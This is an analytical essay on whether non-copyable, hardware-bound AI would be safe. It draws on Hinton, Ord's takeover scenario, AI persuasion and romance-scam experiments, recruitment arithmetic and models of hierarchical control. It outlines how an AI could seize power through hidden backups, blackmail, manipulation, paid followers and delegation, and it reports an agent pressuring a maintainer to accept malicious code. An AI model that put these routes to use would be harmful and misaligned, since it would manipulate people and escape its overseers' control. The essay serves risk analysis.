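# What powerful humans show about the danger of AI that cannot be copied

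## Non-copyable minds and the argument from human history

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts and that hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model on each suitable computer they have. Human minds cannot be copied this way. A surgeon can teach a student for years, but she cannot transfer all of her skill, and her own skill is lost when she dies.

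A non-copyable mind is one whose learned abilities nobody can transfer intact to a second body. All human minds are non-copyable, yet a few people have come to rule millions, and some of those rulers killed on an enormous scale. This history complicates some people's expectation that AI would be safer if it were hardware-bound, with each system's abilities working only on the physical device that learned them. The implications for AI depend on what a mind gains from being copied and on what counts as dangerous power.

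### Digital and analog computation

The usual distinction between copyable and non-copyable machines comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist and a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. He drew it in a May 2023 public lecture, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises, and his later *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* gives a fuller version.

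Any two digital machines can run the same model in the same way, but this uniformity requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacture. Hinton's alternative is to give up uniformity and use analog devices, which work with continuously varying quantities such as voltages. No two analog devices are quite alike, and a network could learn to exploit the odd properties of the particular low-power device it runs on. This would require a learning procedure that can use those properties without an accurate model of them.

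A digital model computes *f*(*w*, *x*), where *w* is the weights and *x* is the input. The device's physical quirks, *h*, don't affect the result, because manufacturers have gone to great trouble to prevent that. An analog model computes *f*(*w*, *x*, *h*). Learning on device 1 finds weights that work well with that device's quirks, *h*₁. With the same weights, device 2 computes *f*(*w*, *x*, *h*₂), which is a different function and may be useless.

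Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, because the learned knowledge dies with the hardware. An old device can pass on some of its knowledge if a younger one practises imitating its outputs, but in his words "education is a slow and painful process". Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change to reduce a model's errors, also scales much better than any learning procedure Hinton knew of for analog hardware. He therefore thinks large digital systems are probably far better at acquiring knowledge than brains are, and the same reasoning suggests that a brain-like machine would share the brain's disadvantage.

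Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, tries to make the idea exact. A computation is immortal if and only if one can assemble it from some class of reference computations by running them in some order and combining their results. For ordinary chips the reference class is the instruction set, the fixed list of operations that every chip of a given type can carry out. Any other computation is mortal. Kleiner leaves open whether a mortal computation is an ordinary one whose details no outside programmer fully knows, or something that standard theories of computation do not cover. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, also start from the inseparability of software and hardware, but they require much more. Their mortal computer has a boundary with its environment, a set of states that it must maintain in order to persist, internal regulation that keeps it in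 those states, learning and inference that serve the same end, and software and hardware that engineers design together. They count lab-grown brain tissue and tiny living machines made from frog cells as existing examples. A chip that had merely learned to use its own quirks would be mortal by Hinton's definition but not by theirs. Hinton's definition is enough for an argument about copying. Ororbia and Friston's also requires a machine organised around its own survival, which a person worried about safety may not want at all.

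It is unclear how firmly the limit on copying would hold in an artificial device. The gears to ascension (2023), a pseudonymous forum writer, suspected in *Hinton* that Hinton overstates it. On this view, training one system to imitate another already transfers a good deal of knowledge. The equipment engineers use to examine processors might transfer more, if a second AI adapted the scan to the new device. The copy would be inexact, but an exact one might not be necessary. A hardware-bound AI could therefore be slow and expensive to copy, whereas a human is, for now, impossible to copy.

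### Three things that copying gives

Copying means making a second working mind with the same learned content. It gives an AI three advantages, each of which affects its power in a different way.

One effect of copying is that a digital model can have many instances, or running copies, working in ten thousand places at once. This affects how much it can do before it has to win over, pay or frighten anyone else.

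Copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose *N* copies start from the same weights *w* and each studies different data. Copy *i* works out a change Δ*w*ᵢ, and then every copy adopts *w* + (1/*N*) ΣΔ*w*ᵢ, the old weights plus the average change, so each learns something from all the data. This works because a given weight plays the same part in every copy. On analog devices with different quirks it does not, so the average would be meaningless. Hinton credits this method for the ability of chatbots such as GPT-4 to learn thousands of times more than any one person, and MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that people cannot share knowledge in this way. Pooled learning affects how much a mind knows and how well it plans, no matter how many places it acts in.

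Backups are the remaining advantage, and they make a digital model harder to get rid of. If someone wrecks the computer it runs on, the owner (or the model, if it has hidden a backup file somewhere) can start it again on another.

An AI can have some of these advantages without the others. One that runs as a single instance with one saved file has a backup but neither of the other two advantages. A fleet of copies that no longer learn has many instances but no pooled learning. A strictly hardware-bound AI would have none of the three, but nothing in the definition would prevent it from sending messages, holding money, hiring people or operating other machines.

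### When power is dangerous

Power is the ability to get what one wants through other people or machines, even against resistance. For example, a man who can order twenty policemen to break down doors has power beyond his own strength. Most power, such as that of headteachers and ferry owners, is ordinary and does no great harm.

Power becomes dangerous when it reaches many people, they cannot easily take it away, and its holder uses it against them. A prime minister with a big majority directs the affairs of millions, but the voters or her own party can dismiss her. A father who terrorises his household may be nearly impossible for the family to remove, but his power reaches only one household. A mild hereditary king may rule a large country for life and leave his subjects mostly in peace, but his heir may not. Stalin's rule met all three conditions. These conditions come in degrees, so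 there is no sharp line, but the argument relies only on clear cases.

Copying affects some of these conditions more than others. Extra instances add scale, and backups make an AI harder to remove. Neither has much to do with whether an AI would want to use its power against people, and making it non-copyable would not change its motives.

### The case for hardware-bound AI

If a digital AI system starts to act against the people who run it, they may have to find every copy, and a single missed file could undo their work. A hardware-bound system is one object in a known place, and destroying that object destroys everything the system has learned. Its weights, if stolen, would not work on any other machine. And since it has learned only from its own experience and whatever others taught it, it should be less likely to know thousands of times more than any person.

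That case seems reasonable, but surprisingly few people have made it in print. The closest is *Geoffrey Hinton Has a New Idea For AI Safety*, a short news item from Weights & Biases, a company that sells software to machine-learning engineers. It appeared soon after Hinton left Google in 2023 and reports that he proposed analog computing as a safety strategy, because every piece of analog hardware has its own peculiarities and a system trained on one would be hard to copy. The item is second-hand, and the danger it describes is mainly that capable systems might pass from good actors to bad ones, not that a machine might seek power for itself.

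The two lecture summaries present low energy use as the appeal of analog hardware, and neither recommends it on safety grounds. So the safety case is mostly an inference from Hinton's warnings about digital minds. If he fears them because they can pool what they learn and outlive any one machine, a mind that can do neither should be less frightening.

Only part of Hinton's warning depends on copying, however. His Romanes Lecture at Oxford, as described by Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema Magazine*, gives a central place to pooled learning, which does require copies. But Hinton also expects superintelligent systems to compete for resources, with the most aggressive coming out on top, and he sees little evidence in history of lesser intelligences escaping domination by greater ones. Rivalry and a large gap in intelligence could both arise with hardware-bound machines, if engineers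 ever made them intelligent enough. Hinton even finds immortality reassuring in one respect, since he thinks that minds which do not die and did not evolve should be less susceptible to religion and war. The research question he calls most urgent, how to ensure that such systems never want to take control, is about motives, and so is his later safety proposal. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025), a *Fortune* article from August 2025, reported that he wanted companies to build something like a mother's care for her child into their models.

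Most other advocates of machines that nobody can clone have different reasons. Ororbia and Friston want to save energy and to model machine intelligence on living things. *Cognitive Silicon* (2025), a blueprint for future computing systems, includes physically bound keys that nobody can duplicate, so that each system keeps a unique identity. It aims for human-like agency and responsibility, and its method is closer to putting a lock on the machine than to Hinton's, in which what a machine learns depends on the quirks of its own hardware.

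Brain-like hardware may also bring its own problems. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rager and Webster said they knew of no active research on interpreting AI at the hardware level, so inspectors might have trouble seeing what such a device had learned. A writer using the name "the gears to ascension" thought this approach was more likely than others to soon overtake the human brain in intelligence per watt, and that the old safety problem would still be unsolved when it did.

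### The counter-argument

The argument from human history is short enough to set out in full.

1. Every human is a non-copyable mind.
2. Some humans have gained dangerous power: over millions of people, hard to take away, and used against those people.
3. So some non-copyable minds have gained dangerous power.
4. If being non-copyable were enough to keep a mind from gaining dangerous power, no non-copyable mind would ever have gained it.
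5. So being non-copyable is not enough.
6. A safety case for hardware-bound AI that rests on this property alone therefore fails.

The opening premise holds even though rulers print their speeches by the million and train deputies to guess their wishes, because neither practice creates a second mind with the ruler's learned abilities. Printing copies only the speech. A deputy learns to guess with his own brain, imperfectly, and may one day use that skill against the ruler.

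The second premise hardly needs defending, and it already appears in the literature on AI risk. In *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's long-term future, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) names Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as people of human-level intelligence who went "from the power of an individual to a substantial fraction of all global power". He says they did this "by using words to convince millions of others" to fight for them, which is why he thinks an AI would not need robots.

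Ord describes a path to AI takeover to show that an AI system could plausibly seize control at all. He was not writing about hardware-bound AI, and his example makes free use of copying. The AI first hides thousands of backups on insecure computers, which a hardware-bound system could not do. It then takes over millions of machines. A hardware-bound system might do this too, but it could only use the machines as tools, not move into them. The AI next takes money from hacked bank accounts and recruits people through blackmail, propaganda or payment, none of which needs a second copy. Ord lists several alternatives for the last stage. A hardware-bound system plainly could not use millions of cooperating copies, and it probably could not use stolen computers to raise its own intelligence. New weapons, manipulating world leaders, and having humans use weapons of mass destruction on its behalf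 all remain possible. A path to takeover therefore exists without copying, though it is slower and easier to interrupt, since whoever finds the device can stop the AI.

### Possibility and likelihood

The strong safety claim is that no non-copyable mind gains dangerous power, so Stalin alone refutes it. Ord chose three of the most notorious men in history, which doesn't affect this refutation but would matter a great deal for estimating a probability from them. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from Ord's book in Nautilus, includes the sentence about global power without any names, and that sentence refutes the claim just as well.

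A defender of hardware-bound AI could make the narrower claim that every non-copyable *machine* is safe, and no human is a counterexample to that. For the argument to apply to machines, it needs a further premise, that a hardware-bound AI could use at least some of the means by which these men rose. Ord's remark about words partly supports this premise, because AI systems produce words well. He also argues that if minds of human intelligence have gained such power, we should assume that far more intelligent minds could too. That step is weaker if the men's rise depended mostly on something other than intelligence, and critics reply that all three took over states, parties or tribes that already existed.

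Even if the extra premise is granted, the argument shows only that danger is possible without copying. Copying could still add to the danger, just as gunpowder changed war even though armies had conquered empires without it. The human record shows that a non-copyable mind has some chance of gaining dangerous power, but not how that chance compares with a copyable mind's. Ord thinks a copyable mind's chance is higher. He says that his conclusion holds "especially" for entities with backups and the ability to turn money or captured computers into more copies of themselves.

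History also doesn't show how likely any particular machine is to be dangerous. Very few people have ever ruled others, which is reassuring, but being confined to one body may explain only a small part of this. Most people never tried, many lacked the talent, and many who did try were stopped by others. A hardware-bound AI might also be much more capable or patient than any human, and its builders might make many, each of which would have to learn for itself.

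The argument refutes the claim that hardware-bound AI would be safe, but not the claim that it would be safer than AI that can be copied. How much safer depends on how much power a single mind in a single body can gain without copying itself, and by Ord's account the men he names gained most of theirs by talking.

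## Persuasion and recruitment: how one person gains followers

Someone with no money, office or army can still gain power by persuading other people to act for him. He has to reach them, win their agreement, turn that agreement into lasting commitment, and get some of them to recruit others. Being only one person limits him more at some of these steps than at others.

Hinton has suggested that a machine could take the same route. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that AI systems could learn to manipulate people by reading every novel ever written and all of Machiavelli. Systems that cannot act directly could then get people to act for them. A good enough manipulator, he said, can "invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself". He was presumably thinking of the attack on the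 US Capitol in January 2021, which happened without anyone being able to copy their mind.

### Reaching people

Talking to a million people one at a time, for ten minutes each, would take a person about 19 years without a pause, or 57 years at eight hours a day. A single device that could converse a thousand times faster would take about a week, running continuously.

Current AI models are not far from writing a thousand times as fast as people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recorded how long elite competitive debaters and AI models took to answer people in text conversations. The debaters took about 95 seconds per reply and averaged 54 words. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. If that delay covers all of the writing, the models produced more than 500 times as many words per second.

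The person being persuaded still reads and types at human speed, but a fast device can talk to someone else while it waits. A typical conversation in these experiments had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A debater took nine and a half minutes to write his six replies, so a million such conversations would take him about 18 years of nonstop writing. At one second a reply, a machine would need about ten weeks, as long as it could keep track of all the unfinished conversations. This is only a rough guide to what a hardware-bound AI could do, because commercial models run in data centres where many instances share the work, and a brain-like device built to save energy might be much slower.

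Broadcasting doesn't require speed. A half-hour radio speech takes half an hour of the speaker's time whether a thousand people listen or ten million, and a printed pamphlet keeps reaching people while its author sleeps. But listeners and readers who have objections get no answer, whereas a speaker in conversation can find out what is bothering someone and address it. A leader without copies can therefore reach a very large audience with one message, or a smaller audience with messages that fit each listener. A fast enough machine could reach a very large audience with messages that fit each listener.

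Persuasive skill doesn't help if people won't listen. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online platforms control access with identity checks, and that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness. Their participants were paid volunteers, and fourteen minutes of a stranger's full attention is hard to get for free. A thousand copies of a speaker would have the same trouble.

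### Winning agreement

The same experiments are the best evidence so far on whether AI can persuade the public. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four of them between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. Software matched participants at random with an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to four world debating champions, and the researchers tried hard to give them a fair chance. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the proposals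 themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After they lost, 43 of them came back for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
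| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models beat every group. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The best individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the average for AI.

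The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they made more factual claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's views shifted. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed and message length, the models made only about 12 claims, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

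A hardware-bound AI would have this advantage if its device were fast, because the advantage arises inside a single conversation, where having copies elsewhere makes no difference. On this evidence, an AI on a device limited to human speed would argue about as well as a very good human debater, which is still better than nearly everyone.

The persuaders in these experiments were strangers, and people may give more weight to a friend or a doctor. All of the conversations were in text, and a practised politician might do better face to face. People may also resist once they know what a speaker wants. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that a chatbot persuades less when it discloses that it is trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated made no difference. If both findings hold, people care more about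 whether a speaker is trying to persuade them than about whether it is a machine.

A few minutes of argument from a stranger may not be the most dangerous kind of persuasion. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people who worry about persuasion tend to imagine a salesman but should imagine an adviser. Suppose that a politician has relied on an AI for months and its advice has usually been good. One day it tells him, falsely, that an old aide is working against him. He has good reason to believe it, because it has been right about other surprising things. His staff use the same AI, so when he asks around, they seem to confirm the story. The post claims only that an AI could make people believe things somewhat outside what they would normally accept. It offers a scenario and no experiment, but the mechanism is familiar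 from royal courts and cabinets, where a trusted adviser needs to persuade only one person.

The post also says that mass persuasion is harder for an AI whose instances share no memory, and it recommends against government-wide shared memory. That precaution assumes an AI that runs as many copies. A single device that the whole government consulted would remember every conversation, and it could keep its stories consistent more easily than many separate instances could.

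### From agreement to commitment

Someone whose answer on a survey moves thirteen points is still far from being a follower. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from their first three experiments rate the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

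The effect on donations faded too. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, competed with 18 professional fundraisers to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers gave the same people another pound about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either.

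A leader whose followers forgot him this quickly would have to win them over again several times a year. Successful movements do something like that through weekly meetings, newspapers, songs and friends who notice when a member stops coming. The effects of repeated conversations with an AI might also accumulate, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

Getting people to act is a different skill from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, the conversations raised the share who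 signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signatures (*r* = 0.05). Filling the conversation with facts about the issue is among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies did best, at 23.7. The changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A recruiter would therefore do well to look for sympathisers who have not yet acted, and a movement can grow quite fast this way without converting anyone.

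Signing a petition involves very little effort or risk. When researchers offered people a tedious clicking task that raised more money for the cause, the AI conversation added only 2.3 clicks out of a possible 100, and that result depended on one of the eight petitions. Nobody has run an experiment in which an AI asks people to risk their jobs or their freedom, and doing so ethically would be hard.

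Romance scams show how much a patient stranger can get from someone through text. Gangs, many of them in Southeast Asia, befriend or court a victim for weeks or months before steering them towards a fake investment, and victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding victims and gaining their trust, mostly by following scripts.

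The researchers then tested whether an AI could do that work. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners whom they believed to be human, although one was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and they complied with 46% of its requests compared with 18% of the human's. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much. But trust grew over a week of messages, which is closer to how people become followers than anything in the fourteen-minute experiments. That trust also depended on deception. A victim is loyal to a lover who does not exist, and the loyalty usually ends when the victim finds out, whereas followers of a political leader usually know who he is.

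### Why followers go on obeying

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguishes three grounds on which people accept someone's right to command them. Traditional authority rests on custom, as when people obey a clan head or hereditary prince because people have always obeyed such men. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's extraordinary qualities, as with a prophet, a warlord or a great demagogue. Legal authority rests on the belief that the rules are valid, so people obey a tax inspector because of her office and would ignore her if she lost it.

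Of these, only charisma is available to someone who starts with nothing, because a custom takes generations to form and an office has to come from someone with the right to grant it. Persuasion therefore mainly builds charismatic authority, although many rulers have gone on to take an office. People also obey rulers they dislike when they expect everyone else to obey.

Copying an AI might not make it more charismatic. Weber describes charisma as a personal gift, and a hundred identical prophets might seem less extraordinary than one. Of Weber's three kinds of authority, a new AI would lack the traditional kind, but it could perhaps gain charismatic authority by seeming extraordinary, or legal authority by being given a role under the rules. An AI that people trust as an adviser fits this scheme less neatly. People follow its advice because it has been useful, which is closer to respect for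 a competent official than to devotion, and that may be enough to gain it followers.

### Followers who recruit

A human leader who spends ten minutes with each of a thousand people needs 167 hours, or three weeks of eight-hour days. If all thousand become followers and each does the same with another thousand people, a million people hear the message within six weeks. The followers give him the same thousandfold gain that the fast device got from its speed. But they multiply only his message, which they carry as a few slogans, a book and some arguments that they sometimes repeat badly, and any of them may leave.

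Most people who hear a message don't join. If each recruit talks to *c* people and a share *p* of them become recruits, each recruit brings in *R* = *cp* others. If the leader recruits *N* people himself, they bring in *NR*, who bring in *NR*², and so on.

If *R* is less than 1, each round of recruitment is smaller than the one before, and the movement stops growing at *N*/(1 − *R*) people, where *N* is the number the leader won himself. With *R* = 0.5 the movement ends up twice as large as *N*, and with *R* = 0.9 it ends up ten times as large. For a given *R*, the final size is proportional to *N*, so ten copies of the leader that each won as many people as he did would make the movement ten times as large. Any other way of winning ten times as many people would have the same effect.

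If *R* is greater than 1, the movement grows until it runs out of people who might join, and the leader's own reach matters much less. With *R* = 2, starting with ten times as many recruits saves only three or four rounds of recruiting. Copying therefore adds most to a movement that doesn't spread by itself. A leader whose followers recruit well can reach millions without copying, though it takes somewhat longer.

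The Nazi Party is an example of growth through followers. When Hitler joined its forerunner in 1919, it was a tiny group in Munich, and when he became chancellor in 1933, it had hundreds of thousands of members. He was a tireless speaker, but he cannot have talked with more than a small fraction of them. Local organisers, party speakers and newspapers carried the message to towns he never visited. The growth was uneven. The authorities banned the party after its failed coup in 1923, and it remained a minor party until the Depression made the public much more receptive. In the formula, mass unemployment raised *p*, so Hitler's talent for speaking, which had been much the same for years, suddenly produced far more recruits.

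An AI could use human followers in the same way, and it would face the same limit. If its message did not appeal to people enough for them to pass it on, a hardware-bound AI would have to do all the persuading itself, and this is when copies would help it most.

### Loyalty to a speaker without a body

Some critics of Ord's comparison of AI with Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan reply that those men inspired loyalty and fear in person. They argue that an AI has no body and would lack the subtle social skills such leaders used to win and keep subordinates. They add that it would have to work through humans who felt no loyalty to it and might replace it.

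The claim about loyalty had an unplanned test in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested online within hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts on X that used the protest hashtag #keep4o. About 27% of them expressed an attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and about 13% said that people had come to depend on it for their work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in different languages, also found that many users described the model as a trusted partner and its removal as a loss.

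OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. In January 2026, it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* put that at perhaps 100,000 people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of them flooded the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was a guest, and he said there that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". Others tried to build replicas at home by training another model on GPT-4o's answers. The second campaign failed, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model left ChatGPT on the planned date.

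So people can become loyal to something they know only through a screen, and loyal enough to organise on its behalf. It is less clear how far the loyalty went. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are likely to be its keenest supporters. Posting also takes little effort. The first campaign succeeded when OpenAI could satisfy it by switching an old model back on, and the second failed once the company had made its decision. But the users did all this without a leader directing them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's feelings can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself. An AI that deliberately recruited defenders might get more from them than GPT-4o did, although asking for help might also make them suspicious.

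Users spoke of GPT-4o as their own companion even though many other people were talking to the same model, so their attachment did not depend on the model being unique. Followers of a hardware-bound AI could at best train an imitation of it, so to save it they would have to protect one particular machine. This could make them easier to defeat, or more determined.

Giving the speaker a visible body seems to matter less than the objection implies. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) describes an experiment with 576 Americans on whether talking on-screen characters could encourage greener shopping and attitudes. It compared human-looking characters, a cartoon beluga whale, a text chatbot, and no intervention. Only the whale did better than no intervention, and its effect on product choice was still present about two months later among the half of participants who came back. The human form gave no detectable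 advantage. But seeing a character on a screen is very different from being in a room with a person, so this is only weak evidence against the objection.

Fear is different because it depends on what the speaker can do to people. Russians who had never met Stalin feared him because his police could come to their door. To make people afraid, a hardware-bound AI would need people or machines that could do harm for it, or secrets it could threaten to reveal. Without these, its threats would be only words, which can fail. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, for example, an AI agent used fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

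The objection is most convincing when applied to a leader's inner circle. Men like Stalin dealt with their closest subordinates face to face for years, and noticed who was nervous and who was getting ambitious. The evidence about chatbots comes from devoted users, paid volunteers and the targets of scams, not from capable, ambitious people who could gain a great deal by betraying the AI. To keep such lieutenants, an AI would probably need to offer them something besides conversation, most obviously money.

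## Hiring and delegation: how one person directs thousands

Money lets a leader direct people who neither admire him nor agree with him. He only has to offer them something better than their alternatives, without first winning their commitment, and one advertisement can carry the offer to thousands. Managing them is harder, because nobody can personally tell thousands of people what to do, check that they did it and correct the ones who misunderstood.

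### What a wage buys

The economist Ronald Coase wrote in 1937 that an employee, in return for pay, agrees to obey an employer's directions within certain limits. Herbert Simon made this more precise in 1951. In his definition, an employer has authority if the worker lets him choose what the worker does from a set of possible actions, such as typing one letter or another, quickly or slowly. The worker usually allows this only for some actions, which Simon calls the "area of acceptance". Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) start from both definitions in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, a study of how large organisations slip out of their leaders' control.

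A typist will let her employer choose which letter she types, but she may refuse to forge one. Higher pay widens the range of orders she will accept, and so does desperation. But the bargain doesn't make her want her employer to succeed, and it ends when the pay does. Milan's new republic, for example, hired the mercenary general Francesco Sforza in 1447. He changed sides the next year, and in 1450 he entered the city as its duke.

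Wealth is a quick route to power because a person can inherit, earn, borrow or steal it without persuading anyone of a cause. Paying 16,807 workers $50,000 a year each would cost about $840 million a year, which the few hundred richest people in the world could afford for years. Yet hardly any of them command a private army. In a country with working police and courts, most people would refuse an order to commit violence, and the state punishes those who commit it for pay. Money buys far more violence where the state is weak or distant.

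A hardware-bound AI could earn money by doing remote work, or steal it. More instances would earn money faster, but a given sum buys the same amount whether its owner has one instance or a thousand.

### Williamson's model of control loss

No employer has time to instruct 16,807 workers one by one, so employers usually instruct a few people, who each instruct a few more. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson worked out what a leader gains and loses by delegating this way.

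Suppose that every superior directs *s* people, his span of control, and that each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what his superior intends. With *n* levels below the leader, there are *s*ⁿ people on the bottom level. The leader's intentions reach them through *n* links, so only *a*ⁿ of those intentions survive. The effective work at the bottom is therefore

*s*ⁿ × *a*ⁿ = (*as*)ⁿ.

Williamson counts the leader's own level too, so his exponent is *n* − 1, but the result is the same. With a span of seven it looks like this:

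| Levels below the leader | People on the bottom level | Effective work at *a* = 0.9 | Effective work at *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 49 | 40 | 18 |
| 3 | 343 | 250 | 74 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 1,575 | 311 |
| 5 | 16,807 | about 9,900 | about 1,300 |

In every row of the table, the leader speaks to only seven people. In the last row, 2,800 managers pass on the instructions. If the managers and workers are fairly reliable, the leader gets the work of 9,900 people. If everyone carries out only 60% of what their superior wants, more than nine-tenths of the workers' labour is lost, but the leader still gets the work of 1,300 people.

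Each new level multiplies the effective work by *as*, so it extends the leader's reach whenever *as* is greater than 1. At *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 7, the multiplier is 4.2, so a sixth level would raise the effective work from that of 1,300 people to that of about 5,500. With *s* = 7, extra levels would stop helping only if subordinates carried out a seventh or less of what their superiors intended.

Wages set a tighter limit, because an employer pays for all of the work and benefits only from the part that survives. In Williamson's version, workers on the bottom level earn *w*₀, and each level above earns β times as much as the one below it. If *P* is the price of a unit of output and *r* is the cost of materials and so on, the net revenue is

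(*P* − *r*)(*as*)ⁿ − *w*₀*s*ⁿ⁺¹/(*s* − β).

Each new level multiplies revenue by *as* and the wage bill by *s*. As long as *a* is less than 1, the wage bill grows faster and must eventually overtake revenue, so there is a best number of levels.

That number is very sensitive to *a*. Suppose that a perfectly faithful worker would produce three times what he costs, including his share of the managers' pay. The employer's gain is then *s*ⁿ(3*a*ⁿ − 1) times the cost of one worker. With a span of seven and *a* = 0.6, the best firm has one boss and seven workers. At *a* = 0.8 it has four levels, with 2,401 workers on the bottom one, and a fifth level would turn the gain into a loss. At *a* = 0.9 it has ten levels and 282 million workers, though the employer would run out of customers before reaching that size. If subordinates were perfectly faithful, *a* would be 1 and control loss would not limit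 the firm's size. No human staff comes close to that, but subordinates who were copies of their leader might.

### Why intentions get lost

Subordinates can lose a leader's intentions without meaning to. Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. The people in these chains often believed they had passed on everything that mattered. Williamson also pointed out that a fully occupied executive can't absorb more information when his organisation grows, so he knows less about each part of it. The loss is greater if his subordinates' goals differ from his.

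Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think control also decays over time. They simulated a superior and a perfectly honest subordinate who exchange orders and reports. Small errors in the reports lead the superior to ask worse questions, which lead to worse reports. In eight of ten runs of 100 rounds, control collapsed suddenly at an unpredictable moment, and the other two collapsed in longer runs.

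They admit that a simulation this simple proves nothing. The collapse also depended on assuming that the reports deteriorate faster than the questions. When the quality of the reports fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, control fluctuated but did not collapse. The Catholic Church has kept a hierarchy going for well over a thousand years, with some notable lapses of control.

The evidence for a ceiling on company size is also uncertain. Canbäck, in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of his 2002 doctoral thesis, observed that no American company had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart and Amazon now each employ more than a million people, so any ceiling on the number of employees is higher than that.

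### Keeping subordinates faithful

Small improvements in *a* compound across levels. With five levels and no new hires, raising *a* from 0.6 to 0.7 more than doubles the effective work, from that of about 1,300 people to that of about 2,800.

Incentives are the most obvious way for one person to direct thousands. A salesman on commission wants to sell for his own reasons, so his manager doesn't need to watch him closely. But he also has a reason to mislead customers or neglect anything that earns him no commission, so incentives work best where employers can measure what they want.

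Audits work where someone can find out later whether a subordinate did as he was told. Suppose a clerk could steal £100, and losing his job would cost him £2,000. He has no financial reason to steal if the chance of being caught is above 5%, so an auditor who checks one transaction in fifteen at random can deter him. Paying the clerk more also deters theft, because he then has more to lose.

Calvo and Wellisz argued that control loss need not limit the size of a firm if employees can't tell when their superiors are monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, citing a later mathematical refutation. Even if surprise inspections made everyone work hard, they would not stop honest people from misunderstanding orders.

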